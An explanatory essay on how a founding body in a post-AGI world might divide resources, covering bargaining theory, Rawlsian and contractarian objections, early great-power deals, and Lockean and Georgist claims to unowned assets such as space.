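# How to divide resources at the founding of a post-AGI order

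## The situation and the choices to be made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Together with capable robots, it could do nearly all productive work. If a new political order were founded at that point, somebody would already hold the land, machines, AI systems and claims to space, and the founders would have to decide who keeps what. The founding division is the first assignment of resources, and of rights over them, under the new rules.

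As of December 2026, no system fits that definition of AGI, though the gap has narrowed fast. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most households still live mainly on income from work.

### Why wages would stop reaching most people

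Wages give people a reason to work, and they also distribute much of what an economy produces. In *evhub's shortform*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes this as an exchange in which capitalism gets labour from workers by giving them a claim on society's output. If nobody needs the labour, there is no longer a reason for the exchange. An employer who can run an AI system for a dollar an hour will not pay a person much more than that for the same work.

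That leaves income from owning things, plus whatever governments or other people choose to give. Suppose everyone also has an equally good AI investment adviser. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates an argument that everyone would then earn the same rate of return, so all fortunes would grow at the same pace and their relative sizes would never change. This assumes that nobody spends a larger fraction of their fortune than anyone else. Someone with a million dollars and someone with a thousand could both become a thousand times richer, but the first would still own a thousand times as much as the second, and someone who started with nothing would still have nothing.

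*Dos Capital* lists the premises behind a harsher forecast, in which the Gini coefficient approaches 1. (The coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything.) The forecast assumes that people with large fortunes find better investments than people with small ones, and that governments do little redistribution, indefinitely. Small differences in returns compound. If two fortunes start out equal and one earns 5 percent a year while the other earns 4 percent, the first will be about 2.6 times as large after a century. Whether the gaps would widen or hold steady depends on whether these premises are true, which is uncertain. Either way, people could no longer work their way up, and what a person, company or state controlled at the start would matter far more than it does now.

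How resources are divided may still matter even if the poorest become rich by present standards. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay from July 2026, argues that energy and matter ultimately sustain years of life and thought. A bigger mansion soon stops adding much, but it is far from obvious that the same is true of extra years, and someone with a thousand galaxies could have roughly a thousand times as many years as someone with one.

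### What a founding is, and what it takes for granted

A founding is the point at which people agree on the basic rules of the post-AGI order, or at which someone imposes them. It could take the form of a convention or a treaty, but it could also happen without anyone formally convening it. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025). Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every domain, might soon do the work that makes up more than 99 percent of the economy. The company or country that built it would have to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. That board could grow into something like a world government before anyone had voted on it.

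The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July, describes a slower route. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. The nonprofit recommends this course but does not predict it. The delay would give a founding body time to deliberate. A board that found itself in charge would face the same choices with less time and less legitimacy.

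The question of how to divide resources rests on two assumptions. The first is that people keep control of AI, so that there is a human decision to make. The second is that the division can hold, so that if the founding body assigns a region of space to someone, others can't just take it. *Dos Capital* explicitly states similar premises, but either assumption could be false. Some people doubt the second in particular, and *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the expectation that property rights will survive to a lack of imagination. The reason to proceed anyway, as Hubinger argues, is that no plan for dividing resources makes any difference in futures where people are dead or powerless, so we may as well plan for the futures where it does.

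### Settling the framework and leaving values open

MacAskill argues in *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) for aiming at a halfway stage, a society well placed to reach one of the best possible futures even though nobody in it yet knows what that future looks like. He advises a founding body against deciding what the future is for and dividing resources to suit. His argument is partly historical. Earlier generations were confident about the perfect society, but their utopias now look dreadful, as ours probably would to our descendants. He also rejects fixing the most urgent problem and then the next one, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and somebody would have to rank them.

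MacAskill describes what a viatopia contains using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", the things rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these are material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional, and it doesn't cover who should own what.

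Viatopia generalises an older idea, the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of it, including two interviews MacAskill gave in 2018. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then delay settling the stars while perhaps ten billion people spent ten thousand years debating what is of value, a short time for a civilisation that may last billions of years. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) made this the second of three phases, after reaching safety and before "achieving our potential" (quoted in *What is existential security*). Proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*.

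The idea suggests that a founding should settle a minimal framework, which covers who keeps the peace, how the rules change, and what protects open argument. The founding would leave questions of value to a longer collective deliberation afterwards.

Resources don't fit this split well. A framework has to specify who may use what, or people will fight over it. But permanent owners will use their shares according to their own values, so a permanent division settles many of the questions that deliberation was supposed to keep open. MacAskill faced this problem in one of the 2018 interviews, when he suggested that one could divide the universe into ten billion equal shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies per person, and let people trade. He expected a pretty good outcome, but wondered whether anyone could enforce the arrangement and whether, if moral questions have a correct answer, many of the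 owners would miss it.

Critics doubt that the two stages can be separated. Removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large and irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, as the EA Forum entry notes, and the reflection was meant to inform those same decisions. MacAskill concedes part of this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he calls it the lock-in paradox. An arrangement is locked in when it becomes so hard to change that it lasts indefinitely, and the paradox is that a society must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

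The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thinks it understates the danger that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, so that everyone else can reflect, could also freeze values. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects that a world governed for centuries by careful, modest people has already escaped most of the bad outcomes, so a plan that relies on such people is least useful in the situations that most need it.

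Hanson's objection applies mainly to a strong framework, such as a world authority that can forbid settlement of space for ten thousand years. A thin framework avoids most of the objection but may be too weak to stop a rush for resources, which is one argument that the division cannot wait. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) suggests that picking the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best end state, and that writers on the far future have underrated ordinary liberal institutions. A founding body that agreed would spend less effort on organising a reflection and more on getting familiar institutions right, presumably including property.

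### The candidate rules

The least disruptive rule formally confirms existing property and sovereignty, so owners keep what they own and states keep their territory. Under equal shares, every person gets the same amount, or an equal claim on the total. Division by need gives more to people who are worse off, or first brings everyone up to a minimum. A lottery gives each claimant (anyone or anything entitled to a share) a chance at something that can't be divided, and those with stronger claims can be given better chances. Other claims are based on the past. Those who built and paid for AI may ask for more, and people who are poor today because of past theft or conquest may ask the founders to correct that first.

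Hubinger made an early attempt to compare rules of this kind for the AI case. He posted it in 2023 or earlier, since a reply to a later comment of his that refers to it mentions sharing property among "humans existing in 2023". He judges each rule by the future it would produce and, more unusually, by how people who expect the rule will behave before it takes effect.

He first considers dividing resources by present control, which gives them to whoever already holds the AI systems, or to each party according to the power it could bring to a fight. The future then depends on whether those owners happen to do good things. People who expect this rule will also race to control AI and spend less on making it safe. He thinks equal division among everyone now alive is no better on either count. It makes the living oligarchs over everyone who comes later, and it rewards people for spreading their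 ideals and creating as many like-minded people as they can.

Hubinger's third rule puts everything under an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals it should, and lets it distribute resources wherever they do the most good, without favouring people who already exist. He finds this close to right, but it gives nobody a reason to behave well now, and the living might refuse to agree to it. The fourth rule gives people resources in proportion to the social value of their past actions, as judged afterwards. He thinks this creates the best incentives, but past benefactors may do nothing good with what they receive. He leans towards a mixture of the third and fourth rules, but holds that the real answer is to ask an aligned superintelligence what to do. In 2018 MacAskill had considered a similar idea, telling the AI to work out what is right and then do it, and had called it reckless because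 it would close off options.

Readers found weak points in the scheme. One defended equal division, arguing that people who want resources to go to the greatest total good can use their own shares for that. Another pointed out that the third rule does create a bad incentive, since anyone who suspects that an optimising AI would recycle existing people into something better has a strong reason to prevent it.

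The most damaging reply is that the fourth rule can encourage people to take gambles that make everyone's death more likely. Suppose someone can take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of personally saving the world. If they stand aside, there is an 85 percent chance that everyone dies and a 15 percent chance that somebody else saves the world. Everyone else should want them to stand aside. But if they care only about the expected size of their own holding, they will prefer to gamble whenever 0.10 × P is greater than 0.15 × s, where P is a saviour's reward and s is a bystander's share. This is true whenever the reward is more than one and a half times the ordinary share, as any meaningful reward would be. The reader who raised the problem suggested either a low cap on what any individual can receive, or rewards based on the value people could reasonably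 have expected to create rather than on how things turned out. Either change would make the rule much less simple.

Later proposals tend to combine rules. A commenter under *In Defense of ASI Socialism* describes *AI 2040* as including the idea of giving everyone an equal share of the reachable universe and letting them sell it. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the scenario also hints at reserving 10 percent for people who behaved altruistically, which resembles Hubinger's fourth rule. Because people can trade their claims for assets on Earth, the wealthy still end up with much of space. Equal initial shares can therefore lead to a distribution close to one based on existing property, so the terms of sale need a separate decision.

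### The decisions in order

A founding body would face these choices roughly in this sequence, although a late answer can reopen an early one.

1. Can the division wait? The body might divide everything at once, release resources in stages, or leave most of them alone until later deliberation has made progress.
2. What is there to divide? Some of it people made or bought. Some of it, above all in space, nobody made and nobody yet holds.
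3. Who receives a share? Living adults are the easy case. Children, future people, states and AI systems are harder.
4. What does a share consist of? It could be an income, an asset that produces income, a right to use something, or a say in how others use it.
5. Which rule sets the size of each share? Existing holdings come first here, because they are what remains if the body decides nothing. Claims from building AI and from past injustice then challenge that baseline, and equal shares, need and lotteries compete to replace it.
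6. What may holders do with their shares? The body has to say whether people can sell, pledge or give them away, and how soon.

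## Deciding whether the division can wait

If nobody yet knows what a fair division looks like, a founding body could settle only the minimal framework now and leave shares and questions of value to later deliberation. By then people should have better arguments and advice.

The trouble is that somebody holds things in the meantime, and this makes the plan circular:

1. Nobody can say at the founding what a fair division is, so later deliberation should decide.
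2. People come to that deliberation with whatever they already hold, such as money, territory and AI systems.
3. Their holdings affect how widely they can spread their views, and how well they would do if the talks failed.
4. The outcome therefore partly reflects the holdings that the deliberation was supposed to judge.

Postponing the division leaves an interim division in place, and whoever benefits from it will have an advantage when the next one is negotiated. How much this matters depends on how large the advantage is and whether it shrinks or grows during the negotiations.

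### What each side gets without a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational bargainers would divide something. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose A and B are dividing a sum S and each of them values every unit equally. If A would get *a* without a deal and B would get *b*, each receives that amount plus half of the remaining surplus:

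A's share = a + (S − a − b) / 2

B's share = b + (S − a − b) / 2

Let S be 100. If neither party gets anything without a deal, the disagreement payoffs are (0, 0) and the split is 50/50. If the disagreement payoffs are (40, 0), the surplus is 60, and dividing it equally gives A 40 + 30 = 70 and B 30. A gets more only because it would still have 40 if the talks failed, not because it made a better argument or added anything to the total.

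Nash derived his rule from axioms, but the economist Ken Binmore prefers a more concrete defence. His *Social Contract II* (1988) uses a model from Ariel Rubinstein in which two people take turns making offers and both lose from delay. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the only outcome that doesn't depend on empty threats approaches Nash's split, adjusted for how patient each side is.

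Patience matters a lot if the talks will be long. If B discounts the future twice as steeply as A does, A gets two thirds of the surplus. People who need the resources soon will therefore get less when they bargain with people who can wait.

Binmore also distinguishes between "no agreement" while the talks continue and "no agreement" because one side has left for good. Striking workers live on strike pay in the first case and could take another job in the second. In his analysis, the strike pay determines the split, and the other job only sets a minimum for the workers' share. If A could get 40 by leaving, but neither side gets anything during the talks, the split is still 50/50, because 50 is more than 40. If A instead gets the equivalent of 40 during the talks and B still gets nothing, the split is 70/30.

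This suggests that a founding body should worry at least as much about what people live on during the wait as about what they own. If everyone drew the same income throughout deliberation, the predicted split between equally patient parties would be even, unless one of them could get more than half by walking out.

### Whether an early advantage grows

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, can test whether waiting makes things worse. Two parties hold 60 and 40 units of resources, and another 100 units arrive, perhaps from space. If they can't agree, they will seize 80 of the new units between them and the other 20 will go to waste.

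Suppose first that each party can seize an amount proportional to its holdings. The disagreement payoffs are then 48 and 32. Agreement saves the last 20 units, which the parties split evenly, so they end up with 58 and 42 of the new resources. The larger party's share of all resources falls from 60 percent to 59 percent. If this repeats, its share drifts towards half.

Now suppose the amount each party can seize is proportional to the square of its holdings, so that a modest lead brings a large advantage in a fight. The squares are in the ratio 3,600 to 1,600, so the larger party can seize about 55 of the 80 units. The new resources split about 65/35, and the larger party's overall share rises to nearly 63 percent. Over many rounds it climbs to about 89 percent. It stops there because the weaker party still gets half of what would be lost without an agreement.

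The amount open to seizure also matters. If the parties could seize only half of each new 100 units, the first split would be 59.6 to 40.4 even under the squared rule, and the lead would slowly fade.

The circularity argument has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, existing holdings will bias a later division. This requires only that holdings improve what a party gets without a deal. The bias is already serious if the later division is permanent, because there will be no further rounds in which it could fade. In the stronger version, delay makes the bias worse. This requires that power grow faster than holdings and that much of what is new be open to seizure. A lead in military AI might meet the first condition. The second depends partly on the founding body, which could wait more safely if it could protect undivided resources.

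### Whether bargaining power should count

Many people would call the 70/30 split unfair, and Rawls (1999) explains why in *A Theory of Justice*. He denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. The principles must therefore rest on facts about people that don't depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate.

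Rawls takes an example from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each disturbs the other. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Failing to agree is therefore less bad for Matthew, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then replaces them with a drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing and a violinist who plays sonatas. By the same reasoning, the drummer may play whenever he likes. Rawls says this result is wrong because the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

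Rawls imagines people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) cites a later passage in which Rawls adds that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history.

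But the veil is a thought experiment, and a government with most of the world's data centres will know that it has them. In an earlier paper, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) imagines people who know their own interests but are equal enough in power that none of them can normally dominate the rest. A real founding body could try to meet this condition of roughly equal power. If fair deliberation requires it, some division of power has to come before deliberation.

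Other philosophers think Rawls asks too much. In their view, morality is an arrangement for mutual advantage, so it has to give every party a reason to join, including parties that would do well without it. David Gauthier, the best-known of them, dispenses with the veil of ignorance, so his bargainers know exactly who they are and what they own.

Even so, Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, excludes whatever the parties gained by making others worse off. If A's 40 units in the earlier example are units that A could take from B by force, they don't count, and the split goes back to 50/50. Gauthier argues that cooperation without this condition tends to be unstable. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's reason for emphasizing the starting point, which is that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

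The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the dilemma this creates. If moral rules already constrain the starting point, it is unclear what the agreement adds. Without such rules, the outcome may be the division by threat advantage that Rawls rejected. Gauthier later gave up on treating morality as a bargain. In 2013 he proposed that people work out what fraction of its largest possible gain each party would get, and choose the outcome that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible.

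Binmore accepts the unattractive side of the dilemma. He uses Nash's rule to predict what self-interested people would agree to, and he says it has no merit as an ethical rule. He also objects that Gauthier chooses a starting point that the circumstances of the bargain should determine. In Binmore's view, an agreement lasts only if each party finds it worthwhile to comply or is forced to. Even if a founding body declares that everyone starts equal, a party that can take 40 units will still have that option unless somebody can stop it.

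Some proposals fall in between. Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, would bring everyone up to a basic minimum and then let bargaining power decide the rest, arguing that cooperation is otherwise unstable. If the minimum were 20 units, the disagreement payoffs in the earlier example would become (40, 20), and the split would move from 70/30 to 60/40. Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, goes further and treats disagreement payoffs as rights, which people should set to equalise bargaining power.

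Despite their differences, none of these theories gives a founding body reason to expect a fair result from whatever holdings exist when talks begin. Rawls and Gauthier both require an acceptable starting point before anyone negotiates, and Binmore explains why announcing one isn't enough.

### What wealth buys in politics

Later deliberation might look more like democratic politics than like a negotiation between two armed parties. The best-known test of how much money matters in democratic politics is a 2014 study of the United States by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. According to The Journalist's Resource, they compared what voters and interest groups wanted on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens and mass-based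 groups had little or none.

Bashir (2015) is among the critics of that result. Such tests are difficult partly because rich and middle-income people want the same thing on many issues. Average citizens then often get what they want whether or not anyone listens to them, and researchers have fewer disagreements to show whose wishes counted.

Comparisons across countries suggest a smaller effect. *Rich have a slight edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) finds that policy slightly favours the rich. It also cites studies of single European countries in which policy leans towards people with high incomes, and similar results have come from Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Incomes in those countries are more equal than in the United States, so moderate equality may not be enough to remove this advantage.

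Political parties do not reliably push back when inequality rises, either. Alexander Horn and colleagues analysed 850,000 statements from election manifestos in 12 OECD countries between 1970 and 2020. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political parties ignore existing economic inequality*, they found that parties hardly respond to economic inequality and that earlier research had overstated how strongly left-wing parties react.

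This evidence supports the weaker version of the circularity argument, though researchers disagree about the size of the effect. It provides little evidence about the stronger version, because none of these studies measures whether influence rises faster than wealth. The studies also mostly compare income groups in countries where governments still depend on people's work and taxes. The effect could be much larger if a few owners held nearly all productive assets and nobody needed workers, but that is an extrapolation.

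### Three ways of waiting

The simplest delay is a moratorium on using resources that nobody yet holds. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a partial precedent. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that the treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The prospect of a review arguably allowed them to sign.

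A moratorium on space would leave the factories, AI systems and rockets on Earth with their present owners. If those owners expand these holdings during the ban, they will be in a stronger position when it ends or when they decide to break it. The ban would also have to cover the solar system, where the problem is more urgent than at distant stars. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that a country or company could become dominant by acquiring resources there. Someone would also have to enforce the ban, and if the leading power does, it will also decide what counts as a violation.

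An interim trustee could instead manage the resources for everyone until deliberation produces an answer. The same essay offers Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. Its members founded it under interim agreements and began to negotiate definitive ones five years later, which came into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. The essay also recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members reauthorise them.

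Such a clause works only if somebody can make the trustee give the resources back. If the deadline passes without an agreement and the resources go to whoever can take them, the strongest party gains by stalling. If everyone instead automatically receives an equal share, nobody has to accept less than that in the talks. But then the founding body has already chosen a division, and later deliberation can only amend it.

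It also matters who controls the trustee. Forethought's paper observes that an enforcer strong enough to hold great powers to a deal would be the most valuable thing to capture. The paper expresses hope that two powers could jointly design an enforcer run by AI systems that are hard to tamper with and easy to verify. That would help, but both powers would have to trust that the technology was reliable before they had seen it work.

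The last option is to ask an aligned AI, as Hubinger suggested. Forethought describes a small-scale version, in which an AI arbitrates a moral disagreement between two people. They agree in advance on a developer they both roughly trust, the wording of the question, the date, and fairness tests the model must pass. The AI may rule for either person or cancel the deal. The paper concedes that the two would have to negotiate the choice of model and prompt.

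One reader proposes a more ambitious version in the replies to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), an EA Forum summary of the paper. The United States and China would build a single superintelligence together, and each would have some influence over its decisions. The reader thinks that one agent weighing both sets of values would handle space better than two rival camps, which might fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race.

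Under any of these schemes, the people who choose the AI, train it and decide whether to obey it keep a great deal of power. Parties with larger holdings would also have more say in those choices, so the bargaining would happen earlier, over the design of the AI.

### The case for agreeing early

Forethought's paper gives a different reason not to wait. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, just as people can insure a house only before lightning strikes it.

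In the main example, two great powers each think they have a 50 percent chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Whether states should receive shares at all is a separate question.

The paper assumes both powers have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and a single unit has a utility of 0. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

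The possible gain shrinks as the odds become more lopsided. The table below shows the smallest guaranteed amount each side would accept instead of the gamble, and how much is left over for them to share.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's minimum | Weaker side's minimum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
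| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but only on terms that favour the stronger side.

Suppose the odds are even today, and that within a year one side will have pulled ahead to 90 percent. Waiting then reduces the surplus from 9,800 units to 6,016, whichever side leads. The paper proves that if both sides share the same information and update on it rationally, the expected surplus shrinks with time whatever the odds are now. This is because neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, and a move towards lopsided odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move back would increase it.

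The stronger side may still want to wait, since its bargaining position is likely to improve. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, and both will do better than if they had waited.

Much of this depends on assuming logarithmic utility. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble as good as a guaranteed 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split, so it would have no reason to share. Some people may well value space that way. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argued that more energy and matter could mean proportionally more years of life.

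The two sides also have to roughly agree on their odds of winning. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. Rival governments in a technological race could easily be that overconfident.

Individuals could gain from early deals as well. Suppose there is an even chance that people will divide space among private owners, and that Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if this happens and 10 if it doesn't. Bob dislikes risk, but Annie doesn't mind it. He promises her 30 units if space is divided among private owners, and she promises him 8 if it isn't. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 units to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would accept in place of his prospects rises from about 32 to about 35. Once they know how space will be divided, the one who would have to give up units has no reason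 to sign.

### Whether early deals would hold

Enforcement is the most obvious problem. No court can force the great powers to keep a deal, and a state that becomes confident it can take everything has a strong motive to break its promise. A reader of Forethought's newsletter version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that powerful parties have often broken their agreements in the past.

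One answer is to proceed in small steps. Binmore describes two criminals who want to exchange heroin for cash, each of whom could walk off with whatever he is holding. They can pass small amounts back and forth, so that neither ever gains much by leaving. Forethought suggests something similar for great powers, which would grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. Each would have to be able to observe the other's strength and care enough about the future. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and inspections for this kind of observation. The method fails if any single step can settle the matter, as gaining a decisive strategic advantage would. Forethought admits that a state might be able to build up the key technologies in secret.

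A deal with an expiry date requires less trust, but whichever side is stronger at renewal will get better terms. Both sides know this from the start, so they may race to be the stronger one by then, and the original deal could break down.

Private deals would be hard to enforce in court. If a government someday gives every citizen a claim on the stars, most of a person's future wealth will be a windfall that they can't pledge today. Courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

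The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. Someone might give up a claim to space because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many uses for it. In an economy without wages, they could never earn it back. The paper therefore calls for limits on such deals, including a cap on how much anyone can stake. Above all, it favours agreements between great powers to share resources, though it concedes that these would be the hardest to achieve.

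Some readers on the EA Forum would change what the parties agree on. Michael Dickens argues that if the United States and China can cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. That would reduce the risk of a foolish bargain, but a party that later becomes dominant could choose the interpreters.

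Under the paper's numbers, the two powers could make a more limited deal. At even odds, each would prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble. They could guarantee each other 1,000 units and leave the remaining 8,000 to be divided through later deliberation. This would protect both from the worst outcome, but they would still need a way to stop either one from seizing the 8,000 in the meantime.

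## Listing what there is to divide, and what nobody made

Even a founding body that only wants to guarantee everyone a minimum needs to know what there is to divide. It also needs to separate what people made from what nobody made, because someone who built a factory has an obvious claim to it, while nobody has that kind of claim to an asteroid.

### The inventory

| Assets | Who holds them now | Where they came from |
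|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and ordinary machinery | Households, companies and governments | Nobody made the land; people made the rest |
| Chips, data centres and robots | Mostly large companies | People made them, with growing help from machines |
| AI models, and shares in the companies that own them | Founders, employees and investors | People made them, partly out of other people's writing |
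| Public territory, including coastal waters and radio frequencies | Governments | Mostly nature |
| Sunlight, metals and room to build beyond Earth | Nobody | Nature |

Some of these overlap. A share in an AI company is a claim on its chips and models, so a body that listed both the shares and the data centres would count the same wealth twice. Governments also have some power over land they don't own, because they can tax and regulate it.

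Every chip and robot needs energy, so energy is a convenient measure of the resources available. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or about 2,500 watts per person. The Earth receives almost 9,000 times that total from the Sun. Capturing 5 percent of that sunlight would give each of eight billion people about a million watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, this could power the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person.

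The Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches the Earth. One person's equal share would be more than 2,000 times the energy all of humanity uses today. Almost all of this energy is unowned, but it is worth something only to people who can reach it, and the rockets, robots and chips they would need already have owners.

### Why income would shift towards hardware

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains which of these assets would earn the most once AI can do all essential tasks. It treats production as a combination of physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital includes chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. Cognitive work can come from people or AI. Each is of little use without the other, since a robot needs instructions and the instructions need something to run on.

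A simple equation of the kind they use, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what happens when AI becomes abundant:

Output = 2KS / (K + S)

Suppose 100 units of physical capital and 100 units of cognitive work produce an output of 100. If each unit earns what one more unit like it would add to output, capital and cognitive work earn 50 each. Now AI increases cognitive work to 900 units while capital stays the same. Output rises to 180, of which capital earns 162 and cognitive work only 18. Without more machines to operate, no amount of further cognitive work could raise output above 200.

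Software can spread to every suitable chip almost at once, while making a new chip takes materials, energy and a factory. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect physical capital's share of income to approach 100 percent, and the shares of human work and AI software to approach zero. Software's share may first rise sharply, until hardware becomes the bottleneck. This all depends on full automation. If some essential tasks always need a person, wages remain a substantial share of income.

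For a founding body, this means a stake in data centres and robots may be worth much more in the long run than a stake in an AI model. Shares in an AI company would stay important mainly to the extent that the company owns hardware, and a tax on the use of AI models would raise a shrinking share of income. Ownership of the assets that would matter most is already very unequal. The paper cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock.

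The forecast assumes that owners earn roughly what their assets contribute. But a company with the only model good enough to run the world's robots could charge the robots' owners nearly everything they gain from using it. Control of the software would then matter for as long as the monopoly lasted.

The paper's equations leave out land and energy. The paper cites an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, a share that has historically been rather flat and may take a long time to rise. But the argument about bottlenecks could eventually apply to land and energy. If robots could build more robots and chips, hardware would stop being scarce, and energy, materials and places to build would limit output. The owners of these would then receive much of the world's income.

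### Claims to what nobody made

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people own their labour, and that they can come to own parts of nature by working on them. He added a condition, known as Locke's proviso, that there must be "enough and as good left in common for others". Pullen (2013), in *An Essay on Distributive Justice and the Equal Ownership of Natural Resources*, describes two ways to read it. Either everyone is entitled to an equal share of nature, or everyone is entitled to enough to live on and some people may take much more. Pullen thinks the words support equality, whatever Locke himself intended. (Robert Nozick's reading is more lenient than the egalitarian one, and he uses it to defend private property.)

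Locke also said that nobody should take more than they can use before it spoils. That limit was always weak, since a landowner could hire workers to use more land. It would hardly restrain someone with a million robots collecting platinum, which doesn't spoil.

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine accepted that private farmland had become more productive than common land, but argued that enclosing it had deprived everyone else of a "natural inheritance". Landowners therefore owed compensation equal to the value of the unimproved land. Paine proposed a national fund, financed from inheritances, that would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Pullen describes these payments as help for the needy, which fits Paine's earlier *Rights of Man* better.

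The American reformer Henry George wanted the government to tax the value of land and nothing else. Owners could still occupy, sell or bequeath their land and keep everything they earned from buildings and crops, but they would pay the public for the value of the bare site. This avoids cutting the land itself into equal pieces. That would be hopeless because plots differ in fertility, climate and location, and someone would have to redraw the boundaries whenever the population changed.

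Left-libertarians combine a similar view of nature with the principle that people fully own themselves, so nobody may force them to work for others. They disagree about what each person is owed:

- Hillel Steiner holds that everyone has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Anyone who takes more must pay for the excess into a global fund, which pays everyone the same amount.
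- Michael Otsuka objects that equal amounts can leave people with very unequal lives. Someone with a severe disability may need more resources to do as well as others, so he would set the shares to give everyone an equal opportunity for welfare.
- Peter Vallentyne also aims at equal opportunity for wellbeing. He frames the duty as a payment, in which people who take more than their fair share owe its full market value to those who are left with less than theirs.

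### Sharing the income from an asteroid

Suppose one person in a society of ten owns a company that mines an asteroid. The mine yields 100 a year. The equipment and effort would have earned 30 elsewhere, so 30 is the normal return. The remaining 70 is rent, which economists define as income above what it takes to get the work done. It exists because the asteroid is unusually rich and easy to reach.

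If Locke's proviso guarantees only subsistence, the owner can keep all 100 as long as the other nine have enough to live on. George would have the government collect the 70 and spend it for everyone's benefit. Steiner's fund would pay 7 to each of the ten people, including the owner, who would end up with 37.

Suppose that two of the other nine people have disabilities, and that each would need 5 more than everyone else to have equally good prospects. Otsuka's and Vallentyne's views imply that those two should get 11 each of the 70 in rent and everyone else should get 6, which leaves the owner with 36. The difference from Steiner's result is small here, but if the two needed 35 more each, they would receive the entire rent. Someone would also have to judge how much they need, which an equal payment avoids.

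The owner would still mine under any of these rules, because the work always earns at least the normal 30. This is the main economic attraction of taxing rent. A tax on the whole 100 could make the owner give up mining, and then there would be no rent to share.

### Whether chips, energy and data count

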